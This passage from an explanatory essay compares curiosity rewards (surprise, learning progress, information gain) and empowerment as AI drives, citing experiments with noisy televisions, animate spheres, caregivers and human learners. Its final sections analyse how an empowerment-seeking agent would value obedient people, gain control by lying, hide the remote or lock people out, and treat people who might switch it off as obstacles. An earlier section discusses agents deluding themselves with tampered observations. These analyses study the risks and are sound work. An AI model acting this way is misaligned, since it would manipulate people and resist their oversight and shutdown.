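3. After a set number of steps, the world model trains on what the agent has observed so far. At the same time, the second network, the error model, trains on the queue. It learns what error to expect in each situation from the world model as it was before the update.
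4. From then on, the reward at each step is the error that the error model expects minus the error that the updated world model actually makes.

The old and new world models predict static equally badly, so the reward averages zero. The agent also computes the reward before the model trains on the new frame, so the agent gets no reward for memorising that frame.

The reward compares the new world model with an average of earlier models because any single earlier model may happen to do well on a particular observation. The paper proves that the difference can then be negative even though the agent has learned something. It also proves that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This result doesn't limit how far the reward can exceed the information gain. The proof also assumes that every observation carries the same amount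 of normally distributed noise, which is not true in a room where a television is noisier than everything else.

In a simple test with pictures of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from Learning Progress Monitoring reached zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts the estimated noise, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits for part of that time. A method that rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones favoured the random digits throughout.

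The next test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. Learning Progress Monitoring visited more places than any other method when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing still brought up random photographs (1,340). In the maze without noise, the similarity-based method visited the most, by a narrow margin.

The difference was larger in a version of MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

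| Method | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting the estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt Learning Progress Monitoring the least, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. Rewarding progress seems to protect an agent against noise but slow its exploration when there is none.

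In Montezuma's Revenge, the new method started scoring after about 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. The reward declined as the agent learned the rooms it could reach, then rose sharply when it entered an unfamiliar part of the dungeon. An agent like this can lose its incentive to explore a place and regain it when the place changes.

### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the objection about forgetting. A good world model should have a low error on everything the agent has seen, so the ideal reward would be how much each update reduces the total error on all of it. Computing this directly is impractical because the agent would have to go back through everything it has seen at every step.

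Fortunately, most of the sum cancels. In (x₀ − x₁) + (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃), only x₀ − x₃ is left. Over a whole training run (and with the discount γ close to 1), each visit therefore contributes

reward = error at the time of the visit − error that a fully trained model would still make

The second term is the part of the error that learning cannot remove. It isn't known in advance, so a small network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain after each update. The critic usually converges before the world model does, because predicting one number is easier than predicting the whole next observation. If the critic's estimate were always zero, the formula would reduce to the plain surprise reward.

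The test used the half-learnable, half-random world where random network distillation had done little better than chance. Late in training, the agent with the critic spent about 70% of its steps in the learnable half, compared with about 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level and 0% for a surprise-driven agent. The critic is clearly an improvement, but the agent still spent almost a third of its time on noise in a very simple world.

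If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the error corrects itself, because the reward there stays too high, the agent keeps coming back, and the extra data raises the estimate. But if the critic treats something as pure noise too early, the reward disappears, the agent stays away, and the critic gets no data that could change its estimate. As with subtracting the noise, the agent could then give up on a person who is merely hard to understand.

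### Two ideal agents

All these methods estimate learning from prediction errors. An ideal Bayesian agent can measure it directly, because it keeps a list of hypotheses about which world it is in. Each hypothesis has a probability w, and gives some probability ν(e) to the next observation e. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w × ν(e)

After observing e, the agent multiplies each w by ν(e)/ξ(e), which is Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain probability and the others lose it.

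Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe several agents that work like this and differ only in their reward. Two of them matter most here:

- The entropy-seeking agent, or Shannon agent, earns −log₂ ξ(e), the surprise of the observation in bits.
- The information-seeking agent, or KL agent, earns the entropy of its probabilities w before the observation minus their entropy afterwards. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

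*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an entropy-seeking agent whose only goal is to explore its world, without rewards from a teacher. Orseau later said in an interview (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*) that the agent worked only in deterministic worlds, and that elsewhere it might stare at a detuned television forever. The information-seeking agent solved this problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that it does not treat noise as information.

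The reason is clearest in terms of averages. The information that the agent can expect from its next observation is

expected information gain = entropy of the overall prediction − average entropy of the separate hypotheses' predictions

This is the reducible part of the uncertainty, calculated as it was for the coin that was either fair or two-headed. With static, the next frame is random under every plausible hypothesis, so the two terms are equal.

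Orseau and his colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent avoids traps it could not escape. This is relevant to Alexander's example of an AI that destroys the solar system to be certain about what is in it. An agent rewarded only for correct predictions might well choose a world where nothing happens, but an information-seeking agent would have no reason to, because it could learn almost nothing there.

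### Hooked on noise

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested such agents in a 10-by-10 grid maze. In an experiment called "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting point produced random observations. There were so many possible observations that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze.

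Another experiment had no such trap, but one tile was slightly random, giving a reward three times out of four. The reward did not count toward the agents' objective. Aslanides ran the experiment with two sets of hypotheses and measured how much of the maze the agents had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

| What the agent is unsure about | Information-seeking agent | Entropy-seeking agent |
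|---|---|---|
| Every tile separately | 98.8% | 72.7% |
| Only where the reward tile is | 77.2% | 65.9% |

In the bottom row, an agent had nothing left to learn once it had found the reward tile. The entropy-seeking agent then stayed on that tile, because it was the only source of randomness in the maze. The information-seeking agent wandered at random, because every action was now worth nothing to it.

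The top row probably exaggerates the harm noise did. Surprise has no upper limit, which made it hard for the planning program to compare options. Another agent, with a bounded reward for improbable observations, reached 86.9%, still well short of the information-seeking agent.

These agents are practical only in small worlds. Aslanides and colleagues point out that even a 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile allows about 70 billion mazes, too many to list. In theory, the agents consider every world that a computer program could simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program can get arbitrarily close to the ideal behaviour if it runs for long enough, but there is no general way to tell when it has run long enough. A practical agent has to rely on something that requires less computation, such as learning progress.

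### A fair coin and an unknown coin

We can compare the rewards numerically using two coins. The agent knows that one coin is fair. For the other, it considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise per flip and no information, because there is nothing about it that the agent doesn't know. The first flip of the unknown coin is just as unpredictable, since heads and tails are equally likely as far as the agent can tell. But if the agent knew the coin's true bias, its average uncertainty would be only

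∫₀¹ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

where θ is the chance of heads. The remaining 0.28 bits are information about the coin. After one head, the agent puts the chance of another at 2/3, and the second flip brings it less.

| Flip of the unknown coin | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 2nd | 0.92 bits | 0.20 bits |
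| 3rd | 0.87 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 10th | 0.78 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 100th | 0.73 bits | 0.007 bits |

Over a million flips, the unknown coin gives an entropy-seeking agent about 720,000 bits of reward and an information-seeking agent about 9. The entropy-seeking agent would prefer the fair coin, which gives it a full bit every flip.

### A limit on what there is to learn

The information-seeking agent cannot earn more in total than the entropy of its initial beliefs. Let H₀ be the entropy of its probabilities at the start, H₁ their entropy after one observation, and so on. The rewards add up to

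(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

Entropy is never negative, so the total is at most H₀. A single reward can be negative, because an unexpected observation sometimes leaves the agent less certain than before, but the expected reward never is. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes knowledge seeking as the mutual information between future observations and the unknown features of the world. This has the same limit, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of those features.

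Each of the puzzle machine's ten switches either works or doesn't, which makes 1,024 equally likely machines and an entropy of 10 bits. The agent can never learn more than that from the machine. In Aslanides's maze, an agent that is unsure only which of the 100 tiles gives out the reward can expect to learn at most 6.6 bits.

A computer might also produce the static with a formula that expands a short secret number, the seed, into an endless sequence. If the agent knows the formula and the seed is 128 bits long, the static contains at most 128 bits of information, however long it lasts. An ideal agent would work out the seed within the first frame and then find the screen as dull as the blank one. A practical agent could not do the calculation and would have to treat the static as random.

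When the agent has infinitely many hypotheses, H₀ can also be infinite, which leaves no fixed limit on how much the agent can learn. The unknown coin is an example, because its exact probability of heads has infinitely many digits. But once the agent has seen many flips, it has to quadruple the total number to gain one more bit. Similarly, an agent can learn from a person only what it does not already know, though how long that would take is a question for later.

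### When random things count as knowledge

Information gain filters out noise only if the agent's hypotheses allow for chance. If every hypothesis predicts exactly what the agent will observe after each action, the average entropy of the separate predictions is zero, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the overall prediction. The information-seeking agent therefore has the same preferences as the entropy-seeking one.

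With ten flips of a fair coin, for example, this agent would have 1,024 hypotheses, one for each possible list of results. Each flip rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, which counts as one bit of information. The agent treats the results as a fixed sequence that it is still learning, and never concludes that the coin is random. It would watch static for the same reason, and so would any agent that ruled out chance.

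Allowing for chance does not solve the problem completely. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits. Chance produced them, but they are now fixed in print, and someone who has read page 50 knows what is on it. If the agent's hypotheses cover the contents of the book, the agent learns log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits from each digit on the first reading, or 3.3 million bits from the whole book. The puzzle machine offers 10 bits. Someone talking at 15 bits a second would need about 60 hours to match the book, even if every bit was new to the agent.

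Information gain rewards reading a book of random digits, which most people would call trivia, because it doesn't distinguish trivia from insight. It measures how many possibilities an observation rules out, and reading the digits rules out every possible world in which the book contains different ones. Learning progress has a similar weakness, because a large enough network could memorise the pages and predict them better next time. Compression progress does better on a first reading, because random digits have no shorter description to find.

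A designer could try to leave such details out of the hypotheses, so that the agent cares only about general rules. But then the agent might also lose interest in one person's particular memories, which many people would find the most interesting things about a human being.

### Why a knowledge seeker would not fool itself

A powerful agent might also tamper with its own observations. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it observes with anything it likes. They asked what four kinds of agent would do with it:

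- A reward-seeking agent sets its reward signal to the maximum and leaves it there. It does so as soon as it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, a probability above two thirds is enough.
- A goal-seeking agent makes the box show it that it has reached its goal, if that is quicker than really reaching it.
- A prediction-seeking agent makes the box show something predictable, so that it is always right.
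- A knowledge-seeking agent may try the box but has no reason to keep using it.

Orseau explained in the interview with Muehlhauser that the agent already knows whatever it would put into the box, so seeing it come out again would teach it nothing new.

Ring and Orseau's more formal argument compares how much the agent can rule out with and without the box. Suppose the agent initially assigns a total probability of 1/8 to worlds that contain such a box, and 1/1,024 to the world it is actually in. Using the box can teach it at most that the box exists, which gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Learning everything about its world would give it log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and it can get the other 7 only by observing the world without the box.

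They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it is the only one of the four that keeps doing what its designers intended. Its advantage over an AI that seeks reward is that it stays interested in the world, but this doesn't limit what it does to the world to satisfy that interest.

Ring and Orseau present their case as an argument rather than a proof, and their knowledge seeker was the 2011 version, designed for deterministic worlds. If that agent could connect the box to a source of real randomness, it would have its own supply of noise to watch. Orseau said that staring at a detuned screen could count as self-delusion. The information-seeking agent would not be drawn to the noise. But a practical version of it might still use the box to supply itself with things to learn, because an agent with limited computing power does not know everything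 its own programs will print. It could have the box run a long calculation and learn something from every result.

### What the agent would watch now

In the room with the four sources, the order depends on whether the agent allows for chance.

| Source | Information gain if the agent allows for chance | Information gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person talking | Up to about 15 bits a second in the words, minus whatever is random | About 15 bits a second in the words |
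| Puzzle machine | 10 bits in total | 10 bits in total |
| Static | Almost none, once the agent knows that it is random | 250,000 bits a second |
| Blank screen | Almost none | Almost none |

In the long run, an agent that allows for chance can learn most from the person, less from the puzzle machine, and least from the static and the blank screen, which are tied. A reward for learning progress produces the same order if the agent measures that progress well and its world model is good enough to follow what the person says. With a weaker model, the puzzle machine might come first.

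The order also assumes that the static is live. If the screen replays a recording and the agent knows this, an hour of static contains 900 million bits that the agent could learn. An information-seeking agent with enough memory would then prefer the static to the person until it had watched the recording once.

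## Offered people, puzzles and noise, what do learning-driven agents watch?

In the most direct test so far, an agent rewarded for learning progress mostly watched objects that moved like living things, while agents rewarded for surprise mostly watched random motion. Two later experiments are less encouraging. In a simulated room with a caregiver, an agent with the same learning reward involved the caregiver less often than an agent acting at random did. In the other, curious agents showed no overall preference for each other over inanimate objects.

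### A room with several kinds of motion

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, put a simulated agent in the middle of a room. At each step, it could only stay still or turn by one of four angles to the left or right. Each quarter of the room held a few toys and some plain coloured spheres that acted out one kind of behaviour. The agent could see only one behaviour at a time. The spheres had no faces or limbs, so the agent had to tell them apart by how they moved.

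Three of the behaviours were inanimate. One sphere never moved, one went back and forth between two points, and one took every step in a random direction. The researchers called four others animate:

- Reaching: a sphere visits the toys in its quarter one after another.
- Chasing: one sphere pursues another, which escapes when it gets too close to the edge.
- Peekaboo: a sphere hides behind a toy when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and comes back when the agent looks away.
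- Mimicry: one sphere moves at random and a second copies its path after a delay.

Each animate behaviour came in a strict version and a more random one, making eight versions in all. The main test room had one animate behaviour and all three inanimate ones. A second, harsher room had one animate behaviour and three sources of random motion.

The learning reward compared the current world model's errors with those of an older one, and the choice of older model turned out to matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues kept a blend that changed slowly with each update:

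old model = 0.9995 × old model + 0.0005 × current model

The blend is on average about 2,000 updates behind. For comparison, another agent used an older model that was only one update behind. If an agent's error falls steadily by 0.2 over 2,000 updates, a single update reduces it by 0.0001, which is too little to guide the agent.

The next table compares the rewards. The first column of figures comes from a regression over 371 runs and applies to the strict version of reaching. "Learning" is one divided by the final prediction error, relative to an agent that turned at random. This score excludes the random spheres because there is nothing to learn about them.

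| Reward | Minutes on the animate object per minute on noise | Learning, main room | Learning, noisy room | Behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, slow blend | 3.0 | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Learning progress, one update back | 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| None (random turning) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
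| Disagreement among three world models | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Surprise | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The first agent spent about three times as long on the animate object as on the noise. The surprise-driven agent spent almost no time on the animate object. These estimates are rough, since the regression explains less than half of the variation between runs, and the figure for random network distillation narrowly missed statistical significance. But the agents rank in the order that theory predicts.

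The agents' attention also affected what they learned. In the noisy room, three of the curious agents ended up with worse predictions than an agent that turned its head at random. For most of training, an agent's final performance was easier to predict from how it had divided its attention so far than from its test results so far. The slow-blend agent typically watched the animate spheres in an early burst, then watched them less as its predictions became accurate.

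The agent with the one-update comparison was also rewarded for learning progress, but for seven of the eight behaviours its attention was hard to distinguish from random turning. An AI rewarded for learning progress could therefore still show no preference for anything if it measures that progress badly.

### What made the animate spheres attractive

Across all the rewards, agents watched mimicry and the more random version of chasing significantly more than reaching. Peekaboo was the only behaviour that responded to the agent, but agents watched it no more than reaching. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that responsiveness makes people more interesting to these agents.

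Mimicry is a surprising favourite, because the first of its two spheres moves as unpredictably as the random one, and the only thing to learn is that the second follows it. The successful agent seems to have preferred motion with a rule that took some time to find. The back-and-forth sphere also followed a rule, but it was too easy. All the animate behaviours follow rules that can be stated in a sentence or two, and a wind-up toy that followed the same rules would presumably have held the agent's attention just as well.

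People don't follow such a short rule, and Kim and colleagues gave their agent a lot of help even with the spheres. They gave it the spheres' exact positions instead of camera images and told it which spheres belonged together. They had first tried a single network that predicted all the spheres at once, but abandoned it when it didn't work.

### A robot that took up talking

Physical robots had already shown something similar in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007), which describes Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a mechanism that rewards a robot for learning progress. The robot groups similar situations and tracks how quickly its predictions are improving in each group. It then tends to choose actions from the group where they are improving fastest.

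*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a four-legged robot lying on a baby's play mat, with objects and a second robot, the "adult", nearby. The first robot, the learner, could move its head and legs and make sounds. The adult robot imitated these sounds, according to *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019).

The activities emerged in an order that nobody had programmed. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues report that the robot's activities grew more complex by themselves. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) set out to explain how children might come to communicate without a special drive to do so. Their robot first concentrated on activities that involved no communication and later moved on to exchanging sounds with the other robot.

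The reward explains why the robot moved on. Suppose its error when batting a toy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and stays there. Batting the toy then brings no reward, even though the robot is now good at it, so the robot switches to an activity where its error is still falling, say from 0.8 to 0.7.

This also gives a reason why interest in others came late. *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms* (2016) reviews follow-up work in which a simulated learner explored a model of the human vocal tract while others around it made sounds. At first it learned most from its own noises. Imitating the others brought high learning progress only once it was reasonably good at producing complex sounds, and it then switched to imitation without being told to.

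The playground result gives some support to the claim that curiosity leads to an interest in others, because the learning robot had other things to do and received no social reward. But the adult robot was a very simple companion that repeated what it heard, so a machine that recorded the learner's sounds and played them back would have taught it much the same thing.

### A caregiver and two balls

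*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual infant in a closed room with a pink ball, a green ball and a more capable caregiver. The infant could move around and swing its arms. The caregiver stood and watched until the infant pointed at something for five time steps. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, the two played hide and seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver fetched the ball and rolled it to the infant. If it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver kept throwing it around the room.

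The researchers trained infants with different rewards, three runs each, and counted the 200-second episodes in which a game started.

| Reward | Hide and seek | A ball game | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 15% | 76% | 91% |
| Disagreement among ten world models | 38% | 49% | 87% |
| Surprise | 7% | 66% | 73% |
| Learning progress, short comparison | 23% | 18% | 42% |
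| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 39% |
| Learning progress, slow blend | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The slow-blend reward, which had done best in the room with the spheres, came last. Its infant played with the caregiver in 14% of episodes, compared with 39% for an infant that moved at random. That infant also learned a worse world model than the infants driven by novelty or disagreement.

One likely reason for the reversal is that this room contained nothing designed to be random. Rewards for novelty and disagreement are good at getting an agent to try everything, and here there was no static to distract it. The infants with those two rewards covered nearly the whole room, while those rewarded for progress stayed in a much smaller part of it. The caregiver also did nothing until the infant happened to point, and an agent can't make progress on a game it has never started. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* found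 a similar weakness when there was no noise.

The games suggest some caution about treating interaction with a person as interest in that person. The novelty-driven infant nearly always got the caregiver to do something, but five times out of six it had pointed at a ball. It pointed at the caregiver half as often as the random infant did. The surprise-driven infant mostly asked the caregiver for the pink ball and then hit it back and forth between its own arms, because its world model never learned to predict the bounces. Doyle and colleagues call this a case of the white-noise problem.

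A second experiment used the disagreement reward throughout and varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% of episodes to 99%. When the caregiver rarely responded, the infants mostly explored their own bodies. When the caregiver responded often, they encountered harder situations and became better at predicting both the balls and the caregiver. Responding had given the peekaboo sphere no advantage, but this caregiver could do things that the infant could not do alone.

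### Another learner, or its shadow

In all these tests, the companion followed a script. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, instead let two learning agents meet each other. They used a minimal setting from psychology in which two players move left and right on a circle. A player feels a buzz on crossing the other player, a fixed object, or the other player's "shadow", which copies that player's movements at a fixed distance. Both players feel the buzz when they cross each other, but when a player crosses a shadow, only that player feels it. Pairs of people who play this spend most of their time with each other.

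The agents' curiosity reward depended on p, their confidence in a prediction about the next buzz:

reward = 1 − p if the prediction was right, and pⁿ if it was wrong

An agent that is 90% sure of a prediction and turns out to be right receives a reward of only 0.1. The largest rewards come from confident mistakes, so the agent looks for situations where it expects to be right but is wrong. This reward is closer to one for surprise than to one for learning progress.

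Over five runs, the agents developed no overall preference for each other. They strongly preferred each other for a short time early in training, but later they would leave and revisit any object, including the fixed one. Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent's predictions always have weak spots, which it can find by interacting with almost anything. When the researchers instead rewarded the agents for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, the agents spent most of their time together. A fixed object cannot copy anyone, so it offered no reward.

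The shadow, which moves like the other agent but cannot sense an encounter, is the most worrying detail for anyone who hopes that curiosity would protect people. In sample episodes, an agent built up curiosity rewards faster with the other agent or its shadow than with the fixed object. This reward gives the agent no reason to care whether what it meets can sense the encounter.

More recent work on language models builds in an interest in others from the start. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divides curiosity in groups of these models into three kinds: novelty-seeking, a wish to fill gaps in knowledge, and social curiosity about what others think and do. A separate mechanism induces each kind, so if the models showed an interest in others, that would not show that such an interest follows from curiosity in general.

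### What the agents could do to what they watched

The agent among the spheres had nine actions, which only turned its head or kept it still. The virtual infant could push a ball, and the two agents on the circle could meet or part. None of them could remove a source they learned nothing from, keep one from leaving, take one apart to see how it worked, or build a better one. Watching also did no harm to whatever they watched, because a sphere that lost the agent's attention kept moving as before.

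These experiments therefore give evidence about which sources a curious agent prefers, but hardly any about what it would do to have more of them. It would be easy to test that more directly by giving the agent a switch that turned one sphere into a copy of another, or one that stopped the runner from escaping. Researchers could then see whether the slow-blend agent, once it had learned the chase, kept the chasers or replaced them.

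### What curious humans watch

Humans are the only curious agents known to value people, so it matters whether their curiosity resembles any of these rewards. Infants' curiosity looks much like a preference for what they can learn. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-old babies and used an ideal learner model to calculate how improbable each event was. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, whereas a surprise-driven agent would have kept watching the very surprising events.

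People also come to like more complexity with age and experience. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* cites several studies in which the maximum complexity that infants preferred increased with age, and *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reports a similar shift as learners gain experience. Even if human company is at about the right level of complexity for a human baby, it may not be for a much more capable AI.

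Adults also seem to keep track of how fast they are learning. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let people divide their time freely among several tasks, one of which was impossible to learn. People used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy, but that rule alone would have sent them to the impossible one. The models that best fitted their choices also included learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer with a source while they were still learning from it. When choosing the next source, they considered both how much they expected to learn from it and how new it looked.

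That attraction to novelty can make people waste a lot of time. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built what amounts to a noisy TV for humans. Their 57 participants moved among 58 pictures by pressing one of three buttons under each, and had to reach a goal five times. Six of the pictures formed a path to the goal. At the fourth, one button led to a set of 50 pictures with no money in it. Under each of those 50, two of the three buttons led to another picture in the set at random.

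The participants knew of three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice they could find only one of them. Those who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking. Still, they searched for just as long in the later rounds as in the second, though an ideal information seeker would have searched less as it learned how the random part worked. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also kept going back, even though they had nothing left to win. Not knowing the layout doesn't explain this well, since 30 of the 57 participants could reconstruct the whole path afterwards.

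A model that sought rarely seen pictures explained these choices better than models that sought information gain or surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues stress that their task differs from staring at grey flicker. It is more like changing channels, and they compare it to endless scrolling on social media. People are thus vulnerable to the television with a remote control, the version that also caused curious agents the most trouble.

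Information gain again described people poorly in a larger setting, the open-ended game world Crafter. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and AI agents there. People's progress in exploring the world correlated consistently with the variety of situations they reached and with their empowerment, but not with their information gain. Human curiosity is probably a mixture of motives, with learning progress mattering most when people choose among a few clearly separate things to learn.

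It is less certain whether this mixture is what makes people interested in each other. Kim and colleagues ran a pilot in which twelve adults watched small robotic balls while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The adults quickly settled on the balls with animate behaviour and neglected the still, regular and random ones, much as the slow-blend agent did. But the sample was small, and the adults already had a lifetime of interest in living things.

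Oudeyer and Kaplan think that children could discover communication through general curiosity, and Doyle and colleagues likewise argue that basic social behaviour needs no special social reward. Fernando and colleagues suspect that humans evolved a separate drive to understand others and be understood by them. They point out that babies only 45 minutes old try hard to copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, and that older infants become very distressed when a caregiver's face suddenly goes blank. A newborn seems unlikely to have learned in 45 minutes that faces are a good source of learning progress. If the drive is separate, an AI could be as curious as a child and still lack the drive that draws children to people.

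## What would an agent that seeks control want from people?

An agent that seeks control has no use for random noise, because nothing it does changes what the noise will show. It would find people useful mainly when they respond to it reliably, and it would gain by replacing them with machines that respond more reliably. Some researchers have instead proposed an AI that tries to maximise how much control humans have. That would be far better for people, although it has other problems and is a different goal from curiosity.

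### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of control in *Empowerment* (2005). They borrowed it from Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender passes signals to a receiver through a channel, such as a telephone line. Noise on the line garbles some of the signals. The channel capacity is the largest average number of bits per use that the sender can transmit reliably.

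For empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver. It sends by acting, the world serves as the line, and the agent receives whatever it observes some steps later. Its empowerment in a given situation is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max (entropy of the later observation − average entropy of that observation once the actions are known)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the agent's available action sequences. The formula resembles the one for expected information gain, with the agent's actions in place of its hypotheses about the world.

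Without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose an agent on a large grid can step in four directions or stay put, and always sees where it is. After two steps it can be on any of 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6 squares, which gives 2.6 bits, and in a closed cell of one square its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even though it was not programmed to prefer open space.

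Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves its room.

### A television with a remote control

Each frame of static has an entropy of 10,000 bits. Knowing the agent's earlier actions doesn't reduce that entropy, so the difference is 0 and static gives the agent no empowerment. A remote control on which every button jumps to a random channel also gives 0 bits, because the choice of button doesn't affect the channel. If each button instead selects a different one of k channels, the agent gets log₂ k bits, which is 3 bits for 8 channels and 10 bits for 1,024.

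The television that slowed down agents in the nine-room maze was an intermediate case. Those agents could decide whether to change the channel but not what would come on. With eight channels, that choice gives them about 0.72 bits of empowerment, less than a full bit because the random channel is sometimes the one already showing. Adding channels would bring this closer to 1 bit but never above it, while the surprise from each press would keep growing. An empowerment-seeking agent would therefore have much less reason to stay at this television than a surprise-seeking one.

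The puzzle machine offers more control. If the agent looks only at the lamp and knows a switch that works, it can turn the lamp on or off, which is 1 bit of control. If it also sees the positions of the switches and has time to set all ten, it can choose among 1,024 arrangements, or 10 bits. The agent keeps this control after it has solved the machine, when an agent that seeks information would have lost interest.

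### Asking a person for one of two things

Now suppose the agent asks the person in the room to hand over either a red block or a blue one. If the person hands over the requested block with probability p and the other one the rest of the time, the agent's empowerment is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| How often the person hands over the requested block | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
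| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| 70% of the time | 0.12 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

Someone who always does the opposite is as useful to the agent as someone who always complies, because the agent can ask for blue when it wants red, but someone who answers at random is useless. A person who gets it wrong one time in ten gives the agent only about half as much control as a perfectly obedient person would. Open refusals reduce the agent's control less than mistakes do. If the person complies 90% of the time and otherwise says no, the agent has 0.9 bits, because it can always tell a refusal from a wrong block.

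An agent that seeks control needs people whose behaviour it can predict from what it does to them, so predictability alone isn't enough. In Huxiu's version of his December 2026 interview, Musk compared many people to minor characters in video games, such as a weapons dealer who offers you a crossbow even when you have just announced the end of the world. The agent could predict that dealer perfectly but would get 0 bits from the conversation, because its words make no difference to the reply.

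A free person fits that description poorly. Someone who picks the red block because they like red, whatever the agent asks for, gives the agent 0 bits of control. The agent gains more control from people who have no strong wishes of their own, or who set them aside when it asks.

Because empowerment takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, it also counts manipulation. Suppose the person ignores polite requests but reliably avoids a block after hearing that it is poisonous. The agent can then get either block by lying about the other one, so it has the full 1 bit. The formula does not score a lie lower than a request. An agent that studied people to control them would learn a good deal about what frightens them.

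People's one strong advantage is that they can do many different things. Suppose someone can carry out any of 1,000 tasks, gets the right one 90% of the time and otherwise does one of the other 999 at random. That person gives the agent about 8.5 bits per request, much more than the television with eight channels. An AI without a body might find people very valuable for this reason, especially those with access to bank accounts or laboratories. But a machine that could do only 362 tasks without a mistake would be just as valuable to it, and one that could do all 1,000 without mistakes or objections would give it nearly 10 bits.

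### People who get in the way

People can also reduce an agent's control over other things. Suppose the agent has a remote control that selects among eight channels, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If a person takes the remote a fifth of the time and puts on a random channel instead, the agent's empowerment drops by 1.16 bits, to about 1.84. That loss is slightly larger than the gain from a perfectly obedient person who hands over blocks.

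The agent could regain those bits by hiding the remote, persuading the person not to use it, or locking the person out. The formula has no term for how the person feels about this. Someone who might switch the agent off would be a much greater obstacle than someone who changes the channel, because the agent can't control anything while it is off.

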